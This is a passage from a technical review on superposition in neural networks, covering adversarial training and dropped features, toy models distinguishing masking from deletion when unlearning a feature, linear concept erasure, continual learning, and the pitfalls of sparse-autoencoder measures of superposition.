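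To show that such features exist in ordinary image datasets, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a trained network assigned them to a different class. They then labeled each altered image with that class and trained a new network on the result. Every image in the new training set looked mislabeled to a person. Yet the new network classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the classes of ordinary images.

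Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and are not useful for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

In Ilyas and colleagues' account, a feature's robustness depends on the data and on the perturbations the attacker may use. In the interference account, it also depends on how the network stores the feature. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

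In Elimadi's first experiment, all 100 features have the same distribution, so none is inherently less robust than another. A model's random starting weights presumably determine which features it drops. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the number of features a model represents even when the data contain no separate class of non-robust features.

### A dataset with labelled features

Elimadi then built a dataset with two classes of features. Of the 100 features, 30 chosen at random are robust, with values multiplied by 6.0, and the other 70 are non-robust, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities. The ordinary model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

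The match is perfect, but the feature sizes make it almost inevitable. The code draws a number between 0 and 1 for each feature and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity S. At a sparsity of 0.8, features that are present therefore have values between 0.8 and 1 before scaling. The average input has a length of about 13, nearly all of it from the 30 large features, so an attack of 10% has a length of about 1.3. That is more than six times the highest value a non-robust feature can take.

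A typical input contains 14 non-robust features. An attacker could erase all of them with a perturbation of length 0.67, about half of the budget. Using the whole budget on one robust feature would change it by only about a quarter.

The threshold from Ribeiro and colleagues roughly indicates which features are worth representing under such an attack. For a one-weight model that predicts a feature from itself, the threshold is the feature's average squared value divided by its average value. If half the loss comes from clean inputs, as in these experiments, the threshold doubles.

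| At sparsity 0.8 | Robust features | Non-robust features | Features in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when present | 4.8 to 6 | 0.16 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Attack length | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Threshold, attacked inputs only | 5.4 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Threshold, equal mix | 10.8 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The attack is far above the threshold for the non-robust features and far below the threshold for the robust ones. This is still true at a sparsity of 0.90, where the attack's length is still about 0.9. That would explain why the number of dropped features did not change with sparsity.

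This calculation does not involve superposition, since the regression has only one feature. It suggests that a network with 100 hidden dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own, would drop the same 70 features. Elimadi does not report testing such a network as a control, and without that test the experiment cannot show that the robust model dropped these features because they were in superposition.

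Low amplitude is a valid way to make a feature non-robust, because a perturbation of fixed length has a larger effect on a small signal. But the features that Ilyas and colleagues studied predict a label in natural images, and the toy model's only labels are its inputs. Elimadi acknowledges that the dataset only approximates their distinction between robust and non-robust features, and that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the two amplitudes.

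The first experiment is better evidence for the interference account, even though its result is less tidy. Its attack length of 0.4 is well below the threshold of 0.90, so the model should keep a feature that has its own dimension, though at reduced strength. Something about sharing dimensions probably explains the result.

### Measuring the interference of dropped features

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features were the ones with the most harmful interference. The measurement behind this claim has several problems, starting with the formula. The paper defines the interference matrix as WWᵀ. Since W has 20 rows and 100 columns, WWᵀ is a 20 by 20 matrix that measures how strongly each pair of hidden dimensions responds to the same features. The overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. Only WᵀW has a row for each feature, so the comparison between kept and dropped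 features requires it. The formula may be a misprint, but the paper's code listing can't confirm this because it covers only the data generation.

Even with the correct matrix, the totals would be hard to interpret. Elimadi scales every arrow to length one, then adds up each feature's signed overlaps with the others. Kept features had totals close to −1, which Elimadi interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs. But a feature in a pentagon also has a total of −1 (2 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.81), as does a feature in any group of unit arrows that cancel one another out, so the total does not distinguish pairs from denser arrangements. Squaring the overlaps before adding them would distinguish a pair, with a total of 1, from a pentagon, with a total of 1.5.

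Dropped features had higher totals, between 0 and 2. But their arrows were shorter than 0.01 before Elimadi scaled them to length one, so their directions may be little more than leftovers from training. An arbitrary direction has a total of zero with any group of arrows that cancel out, which is already higher than −1. The gap between kept and dropped features could therefore appear even if interference had not affected which features the network dropped. At their actual length, the dropped features cause almost no interference. Elimadi would have to measure their overlaps earlier in training, while their arrows were still long, to find out whether interference led the network to drop them.

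## Toy models: training one output to stay silent

In theory, unlearning a feature frees room for the others only if it deletes the feature rather than masking it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a toy model that let them distinguish deletion from masking. They trained a network to output 16 features, trained it to stop outputting one, and then looked for that feature in the hidden layer.

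### The model and the penalty

Each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the 16 numbers into four hidden dimensions and rebuilds them:

h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Elhage and colleagues used one matrix both to store features and to read them back. Here an encoder E stores them and a separate decoder U reads them, so training can change an output without changing how the layer stores the feature. The layer stores feature B along e_B, a column of E, and B's output reads it along u_B, a row of U.

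After ordinary training, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on B's output:

L = average of (1/16) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²

The loss still includes B's reconstruction error, but the penalty on B's output has 16 times its weight. For an input with B at strength t, the output that minimizes the loss is t/17. This is nearly silent, but it ranks inputs exactly as well as before, and multiplying it by 17 recovers the old output. So even perfect training on this loss would not require the network to stop representing B.

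In the main experiments, B forms an antipodal pair with another feature, A, and both have length 0.2. The researchers imposed this arrangement, but it can also arise by itself. When the encoder learned freely, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if the two features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 if they never occurred together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also finds antipodal pairs in autoencoders with a ReLU, except when the hidden layer is very narrow.

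### Why no linear edit can separate the pair

One way to remove B would be to apply a linear map P to the hidden layer. If A and B form an antipodal pair, they contribute e_B(x_B − x_A) to that layer. Any P that sends e_B to zero also sends −e_B, A's direction, to zero, so it removes A along with B.

If the two directions overlap without being opposite, a linear map can remove B and keep A, but only by stretching something else. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, both of length one, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. We can split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular direction s:

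u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

The map has to send v to zero and leave u unchanged. Only the second part of u survives, so P has to turn √(1 − ρ²) s into the whole of u. It must therefore stretch s by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²)

The factor is 1.7 for two non-neighbouring arrows in the pentagon, where ρ is −0.81, and 7.1 when ρ is −0.99. At that value, a third feature stored along s would come out seven times too strong and pointing in A's direction, so A's output would respond to it.

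Settling for an approximate edit does not help much. Suppose the map may shift A by δ, may leave a remnant of B of length ε, and may not stretch any direction by more than a factor K. Samanta and colleagues show that

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = −0.99 and with no stretching allowed (K = 1), the left side must be at least 0.86, so the edit must either damage A badly or leave most of B in place.

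These limits apply to methods that erase concepts from a model's activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest change that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. They proved that linear classifiers fail if and only if the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. Their guarantee does not cover other features, and Samanta and colleagues measured what happened to A when they applied the method to 30 antipodal models.

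AUROC measures detection as the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LEACE reduced the AUROC of B's output from 0.853 to 0.502, but A's mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.044. An output that always reported A as absent would have an error of about 0.041, so A's output was no longer useful.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) extends LEACE to protect a second concept. Its method, SPLICE, leaves the covariance between the activations and the protected concept unchanged. SPLICE requires that the two concepts do not share a direction once the data are rescaled to vary equally in all directions, so it cannot be used on the antipodal pair.

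Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the second concept can distort the activations. They tested SPLICE on Llama language models, removing gender stereotypes about professions while protecting factual gender, as in "waitress". Before SPLICE, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 in Llama 2 7B and by 19.0 in Llama 3 8B. After SPLICE, the multipliers were 24.3 and 13.4, so the models' behaviour changed even though SPLICE exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and the protected concept.

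### Masking: the encoder stays fixed

The output layer can silence B without changing the hidden layer, because the ReLU turns any negative score into zero. Samanta and colleagues first trained with the encoder fixed, so the penalty could change only B's row of the decoder and B's bias. A's error did not change.

Across 100 antipodal models, the AUROC of B's output after this training was 0.505. Restoring only B's bias, a single number, to its value before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

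If an input contains only B, at strength m, the score before the ReLU is

z = (u_B·e_B)m + b_B

The product u_B·e_B was positive in all 100 models, so B still raised its own score. Training had lowered the bias until the score was almost always negative, and the ReLU then set the output to zero. An output that is always zero has no gradient, which helps explain why training got stuck before reaching the better solution of t/17.

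Changing a bias shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot undo changes to B's decoder row. In a separate group of 30 models, B's AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the researchers restored the bias. Restoring both the bias and the row recovered the original output exactly, while restoring the row alone gave an AUROC of 0.557.

Even the original output could not reproduce B perfectly, because A and B affect the hidden layer only through the difference x_B − x_A. For example, an input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 has the same effect as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

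As Samanta and colleagues point out, the design guarantees that B survives in the hidden layer, because the fixed encoder stores B exactly as before. The new finding is that B's own readout still contained a useful score, which a single threshold kept out of the output. This result did not depend on the antipodal arrangement. The researchers tried 15 angles between A and B, down to a right angle, and the AUROC after restoring the bias was between 0.810 and 0.817 at all of them.

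They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which made the silent output large again. But the output responded more strongly to A than to B, and its AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A test that measured only how much B's output rose on inputs containing B would have counted this as a recovery.

Restoring the bias worked less well in other networks. In 30 models that had learned their own encoders, it raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658. With an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, the AUROC rose only from 0.509 to 0.538, even though the first layer still stored B in full. With the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, suppression cut the typical size of the output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851, so there was almost nothing to recover. A successful bias test therefore shows that B is still there, but B can also remain when the test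 fails.

### Attenuation: the encoder can change

When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of e_B fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe of the hidden layer did hardly better. When the encoder learned at a tenth of the decoder's rate, the length still fell to 0.0126.

The penalty on B's output was not necessary for this. The researchers took the 30 antipodal models with masked outputs, unfroze the encoder and continued training in three ways. The last three rows of the table show the results.

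| Training | Length of e_B | AUROC of a linear probe for B | Error on the other 15 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, encoder fixed | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.0228 |
| Suppression, encoder trained | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.0152 |
| No suppression, encoder trained | 0.3405 | 0.784 | 0.0165 |
| Other outputs only, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.0152 |
| Other outputs only, B never in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.0162 |
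| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.0270 |

Training only the other 15 outputs, with B's output left out of the loss, almost eliminated B's direction. When B never appeared in the inputs, its encoder column had no gradient and kept its length. Training only B's output hardly shortened the column, probably because a silent ReLU passes back almost no gradient.

B's direction shrinks because of interference. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden layer cannot help to predict them and only adds noise to their outputs. Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let v be B's direction in the encoder, σ² the variance of x_B, and H a matrix that measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. Their loss is

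L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/16) vᵀHv

To derive this, we write each output's error as its error without B plus a term proportional to B's deviation from its average. When we square the sum and average it, the cross term vanishes because the deviation has mean zero and is independent of everything else. This leaves an added term that grows with the square of B's length. Gradient descent reduces that term by shrinking v, except along directions to which none of the other outputs respond.

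In ordinary training, B's own output is a reason to keep B despite this drawback. Once the output is silenced, only the drawback remains. This is like reducing B's importance to zero in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, where a feature of low enough importance gets no capacity.

The theorem also suggests that attenuation depends on the number of outputs relative to the layer's dimensions. Here, fifteen outputs read four dimensions, so every direction is probably read by at least one of them. In a layer with spare dimensions, B could lie in a direction that no other output reads, and nothing would shrink it.

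The theorem assumes that the decoder is fixed, that B does not affect which ReLUs are open, and that B is independent of the other features. If B helped to predict one of them, keeping part of B could lower the training loss. Knowledge that developers want to remove from a language model is often related to knowledge they want to keep, so attenuation may be weaker in language models.

### Attenuation is not deletion

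Masking suppresses a feature's output but leaves its direction in place. Attenuation shrinks the direction itself. Deletion would mean that no predictor, however flexible, could detect from the hidden layer whether the feature was present.

Samanta and colleagues looked for what was left of B with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can detect nonlinear patterns. Their AUROC was 0.931 before suppression and 0.722 after attenuation, where the linear probe had found almost nothing. Adding random noise a tenth the typical size of the hidden layer's activations lowered the AUROC after attenuation to 0.502, but lowered the AUROC before suppression only to 0.915.

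A simple calculation suggests that the remaining signal was in the inputs that contain none of the other 15 features, about 21% of the total. On those inputs the hidden layer is exactly zero if B is absent and slightly different from zero if B is present, however short its arrow. A predictor that recognised only these cases and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.69, close to what the trees achieved. Activations in a large network are unlikely to be exactly zero, so a remnant this faint might be much harder to find there.

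Whether B still counts as represented depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover the feature, from non-linear superposition, where only a more flexible decoder can. Both require accurate recovery of the feature's value, and an AUROC of 0.72 is probably too low for either. Guo and colleagues would not count B either, because they treat a feature whose arrow has near-zero length as not represented.

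### What happens to the freed room

With the encoder fixed, masking does not change any feature's direction, length or capacity. This mask also needs no new feature, because lowering one bias is enough.

Attenuating B frees most of the space it took up. Within the antipodal pair alone, A and B each start with half a dimension. When B's length falls to 0.0023 and A's stays at 0.2, B's share drops to about 0.0001 of a dimension, and A's rises to almost the whole dimension.

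The only evidence that other features used this room is that the error on their outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that drop came from unfreezing the encoder, since training without the penalty reduced the error to 0.0165. Suppressing B lowered it by about another 8%. In the 30 models that had learned their own encoders, the corresponding errors were 0.0149 and 0.0146, a difference of 2%.

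B's length varied widely among the models trained without the penalty. It averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.37, which suggests that some of these models nearly dropped B without any suppression while others strengthened it. The models had only four dimensions for sixteen features, and they did not always represent B.

Samanta and colleagues do not measure features per dimension or report how the other features' directions changed. Their experiments show no sign of denser packing with either masking or attenuation.

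### Toy models where retraining increases overlap

When a network learns new tasks, the features it learned earlier can overlap more with others. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) stored 80 features in 20 dimensions and trained on five tasks in turn. Each task had five linear readouts, called probes. The researchers measured separately whether a feature's vector became shorter and whether its direction overlapped more with others.

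If each task used its own features and the old ones never appeared in the inputs, the old features kept nearly all their capacity. This matches the table row in which B was never in the inputs. If the old features still appeared but were useless for the new task, they faded, as B did, but also overlapped more.

Masip and colleagues attribute the overlap to the directions that the new probes do not read. Training stops changing an old feature once it lies in those directions, so old features get pushed towards them. Five probes in 20 dimensions leave 15 such directions, where the old features end up overlapping. In the model of Samanta and colleagues, the other outputs probably left no such directions, which may be why B simply shrank.

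This crowding does not necessarily raise features per dimension, because that measure falls as features fade, even if the angles between them shrink. Both the fading and the smaller angles would make the old features harder to read.

Masip and colleagues also derive what happens when tasks share outputs and the target for every old class is zero, which is close to training those outputs to stay silent. The zero targets add a force that pushes features away from the directions the old outputs read. With the cross-entropy loss common in classifiers, this force is strong only when the network misclassifies a new example as an old class.

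Masip and colleagues tested both arrangements in a small image transformer, estimating its features with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on several versions of a network at once. Features mainly faded when each task had separate outputs, while overlap increased more when the tasks shared outputs. The experiment followed only the five most important features of each task, and they describe the results as preliminary.

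In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied a toy classifier that learned new tasks while rehearsing examples from old ones. Each task introduced new features. Overlap between features dipped when a task began, then recovered and kept growing. Weakly represented features with a lot of overlap were the most likely to be lost, whereas strongly represented features usually survived even when they overlapped with many others.

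The overlap measure for feature i sums the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction. This sum rises when those vectors grow longer, even if no angle changes, so part of the increase may reflect stronger features rather than tighter packing. But the overall pattern fits the theory, since rehearsal trains the network to keep old features while it learns new ones. Silencing an output removes the training pressure to keep one feature and adds no new features.

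## Measuring superposition when the features are unknown

The feature directions in an image classifier or a language model are unknown, so researchers cannot calculate features per dimension. Instead, they use an SAE to estimate how crowded a layer is. Much of the evidence from trained networks comes from two such estimates, the number of SAE latents weighted by how much each is used, and the SAE's reconstruction error.

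### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues proposed the weighted count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They run many inputs through the network, add up the activation of each latent, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

F, the number of effective features, equals the number of latents if all latents have equal shares of the activation, and is close to 1 if one latent has almost all of it. The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

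The table shows how F behaves in a layer of three neurons.

| Shares of the latents | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.45 |

The layers in the first three rows each have four features in three dimensions, so all three are in superposition. F/N still ranges from 0.85 to 1.33, because it depends on how evenly the network uses its features. Fine-tuning that made a rare feature fire more often could raise F without adding a feature or changing any direction. The last row shows the same network as the first, but the SAE has split one of the large latents into two equal halves, which raises F by a third.

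Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, with feature sparsity between 0.1% and 99.9%. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations and compared F with a reference value from the model's own weights, finding a correlation of 0.94. Applying the squared Frobenius norm to the SAE's weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the correct values ranged from 1 to 4.

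A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that F can distinguish layers with a lot of superposition from layers with little, but weaker evidence that it can detect a small change. The test models covered a wide range of superposition, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and about 12% of the variance remained unexplained. That unexplained variance could easily obscure an intervention's effect if it changed superposition by only a few percent.

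### When the count depends on the SAE

F also depends on how the SAE was trained. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on networks with 64 hidden neurons, whose task limited the number of meaningful features. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary (the SAE's set of latents) grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing up to the largest dictionary, 16 times the width of the layer. They attribute this growth to the SAE splitting features into finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether.

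They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not reading F as a literal count. Their results for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, show why. In that layer, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but the paper gives F as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another.

Identical SAE settings may not be enough if an intervention changes the size of the activations. Doubling the activations while keeping the penalty fixed has the same relative effect as halving the penalty. Suppose two latents at right angles are active equally often, with true strengths 1 and 0.2. In an SAE with unit-length directions, the penalty lowers each active latent by λ/2. At λ = 0.2, the measured strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, and F is 1.38. If every activation in the network doubles, the measured strengths are 1.9 and 0.3, and F rises to 1.49. Rescaling each network's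 activations to the same overall size before training the SAE removes this problem.

### Reconstruction error at fixed sparsity

Gorton and Lewis used the other proxy to compare ordinary and adversarially trained image networks. They gave each SAE the same number of latents per dimension, allowed the same number to be active at once, and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition.

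Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why superposition should raise the SAE's error. A more crowded layer has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them will be active on a typical input. The feature directions are also closer together, so the SAE will sometimes mistake one strong feature for several others or leave out weak ones. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what, other than less superposition, could lower the error.

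An SAE's reconstruction error could fall for several reasons other than a change in superposition. One is that fewer features are active at once. Suppose a layer has no superposition because each of its 100 features has its own dimension, and 20 equally strong features are active on every input. An SAE that has found all 100 but can use only 8 at a time leaves 60% of the squared activation unexplained. If an intervention cuts the number of active features to 10, the unexplained share falls to 20%, even though each feature still has its own dimension.

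The number of dimensions the activations occupy also matters. If they vary along only eight directions, eight latents can reconstruct them perfectly, whatever the features are.

Noise has the opposite effect. In a control reported by Shi and colleagues, Gao and others trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, which has no features. The reducible error was proportional to dictionary size to the power of −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the reducible error on the random data and 16% on the real activations. An intervention that made activations noisier would add error that larger SAEs could barely reduce.

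Larger dictionaries may never remove all the error in real models. The curve that Engels and others fitted to SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 9B levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has derived this limit from superposition. The lower bound on interference between features does not imply it, because an SAE's error measures how well it reconstructs activations, not how well it recovers features.

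Experiments on artificial data confirm that reconstruction can change while superposition stays the same. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. When they made features more likely to occur together, most SAEs explained more of the variance, though the feature directions were unchanged. When they made the strength of each feature vary widely, every SAE explained less of the variance.

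An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without finding the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. Nearly random directions can therefore account for most of the variance that a fully trained SAE explains.

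Gorton and Lewis standardized each network's activations, which corrects for differences in scale but not in noise, dimensionality or the number of features active at once.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Both proxies assume that latents correspond at least roughly to features, but the SAE's training objective can favour latents that don't.

The clearest case is splitting, where a dictionary uses several latents for one feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on data with just two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. An effective-feature count based on the larger dictionary could be hundreds of times too high.

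Absorption happens when one feature only occurs together with another. For example, the word "short" always comes with the feature "begins with S". Suppose "begins with S" has direction w₁ and the word "short" has direction w₂, at right angles to w₁. An accurate SAE would activate a separate latent for each feature on "short". But an SAE can also use a single latent pointing along w₁ + w₂ and leave the "begins with S" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, and if all directions have length one, the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to √2.

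Absorption happens in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and others found a latent that detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Across the SAEs they tested, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These figures come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

Absorption also distorts the angles between latents. The latent along w₁ + w₂ has a cosine of 0.71 with the latent along w₁, although the features themselves are orthogonal. A researcher who measured superposition by these angles would wrongly conclude that the features overlap strongly.

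Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem and merge features that often occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs that allow too few active latents can do this too. If an intervention raises the number of active features and the comparison holds sparsity fixed, a limit on active latents that suited the original network may be too low for the altered one, and the new SAE will then merge features that the old one kept apart.

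### Different seeds, different latents

The random weights an SAE starts from affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

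For Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with only 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so they were not simply failures.

Someone who trained one SAE before an intervention and another afterwards would therefore find that most latents had changed, even if the intervention had done nothing. A fair baseline is the difference between two SAEs trained on the unaltered network with different seeds. Only a larger difference than this is evidence that the network changed.

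The instability is smaller in some settings. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between top-k SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a study of two small GPT-2 SAEs, with 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of one SAE's latents had a close match in the other. That study used a looser test, comparing only decoder directions and letting several latents share the same match.

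A measure such as F, which adds up activation over all latents, may also vary less across seeds than the individual latents do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable latents have little effect individually, but together they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Different SAEs seem to divide the same subspace in different ways, so F would still depend on how finely each SAE divides it.

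### What denser packing should do to an SAE

If an intervention increased superposition, an SAE would need a larger dictionary to represent the additional features. If those features were as frequent as the old ones, more latents would also have to be active at once. The feature directions would be closer together, making it harder to identify which features were present. A larger dictionary and more active latents might also make SAEs less reproducible, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in both cases.

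The numbers in *SynthSAEBench* give a sense of how serious the third difficulty is. Its inputs contain 34 active features on average. The table shows what happens if 16,384 features have random directions and we look for each one with a simple readout along its direction, assuming the 34 active features are equally strong.

| Dimensions | Features per dimension | Largest overlap of a typical feature | Typical false signal | Absent features that read above half strength |
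|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | about 6 |
| 768 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.21 | about 140 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.26 | 0.36 | about 1,400 |

The false signal is the combined interference from the active features, with a typical size of √(34/m) in m dimensions. In the widest layer, a threshold at half strength gives about 6 false detections alongside the 34 real features. In the narrowest layer, false detections outnumber real ones by about forty to one. An SAE can do better than this readout by learning separate encoder directions and thresholds, but it has to overcome the same interference.

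As with the Welch bound, losing dimensions increases overlap much more than gaining features does. With 100 times as many features in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap would rise only from 0.15 to about 0.18.

### Recovery of known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the width of the layer from 1,536 dimensions down to 256. The features and their frequencies stayed the same, so the main change was in how much the features overlapped, much as if a network had lost neurons but kept all its features. They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents and about 25 active at once.

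Four of the five SAEs explained less of the variance as superposition rose, as Gorton and Lewis assumed. The exception was the matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is left of the activation. It explained *more* of the variance in narrower layers, even though its latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was fitting the overlaps between features. Someone using this kind of SAE would wrongly conclude from the lower reconstruction error that superposition had fallen.

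In the standard version, with 768 dimensions, no SAE recovered the features well. The best reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting its matched features. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected, and 1 is perfect.) Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Most of the information was therefore easy to read, but the SAEs did not find it without labels. So a drop in SAE performance after an intervention does not show that the features have become unreadable.

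The kind of SAE can matter more than the density. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions (32 per dimension) and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. When all features were equally frequent, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. It recovered only 3 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three kinds tested recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

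*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how far reconstruction and feature recovery can diverge on a single network, a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

| Latents active at once | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
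|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the highest loss was the only one that found every feature. With 9 or 13 active latents in 8 dimensions, an SAE can rebuild almost any activation from directions unrelated to the features. Reconstruction errors are therefore not comparable between SAEs with different numbers of active latents.

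A recovered feature may still be useless for monitoring. If two features form an antipodal pair and matching ignores sign, a latent that points along one also counts as a match for the other, even though it stays at zero when that other feature is present. In Bal's well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired for them. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 did, mostly because other latents took the few available places. If denser packing produced more antipodal pairs, it could create more of these blind spots, and a cosine score would not reveal them.

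Unfinished training can also look like superposition, even when the features are known. Bal trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps because each had appeared in so few examples, but none did after 8,000 steps. A network measured soon after pruning or fine-tuning could show the same sharing for the same reason, and more training might be enough to undo it.

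## Image networks: adversarial training

Two studies have used these proxies to compare image classifiers trained with and without adversarial examples, with conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained networks better, and concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that the number of effective features can fall or rise, depending on how hard the task is relative to the network's size.

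Both studies include ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, and both studies count a layer's channels as its dimensions. Bereska and colleagues also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

| | Gorton and Lewis | *Superposition as Lossy Compression* |
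|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Networks | ResNet-18 | Small MLPs and CNNs, ResNet-18 |
| Proxy | SAE reconstruction error | Effective features, relative to ordinary training |
| SAE latents per dimension | 8 | 4 |
| Standardized activations | Yes | None listed |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer or more effective features |

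### Robust ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis used published networks that Salman and others had trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 5. Even a perturbation of length 5 is faint. If it is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

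They trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four stages. The SAEs' error was lower for more robust networks, whether an SAE could use 8, 16 or 32 latents at once.

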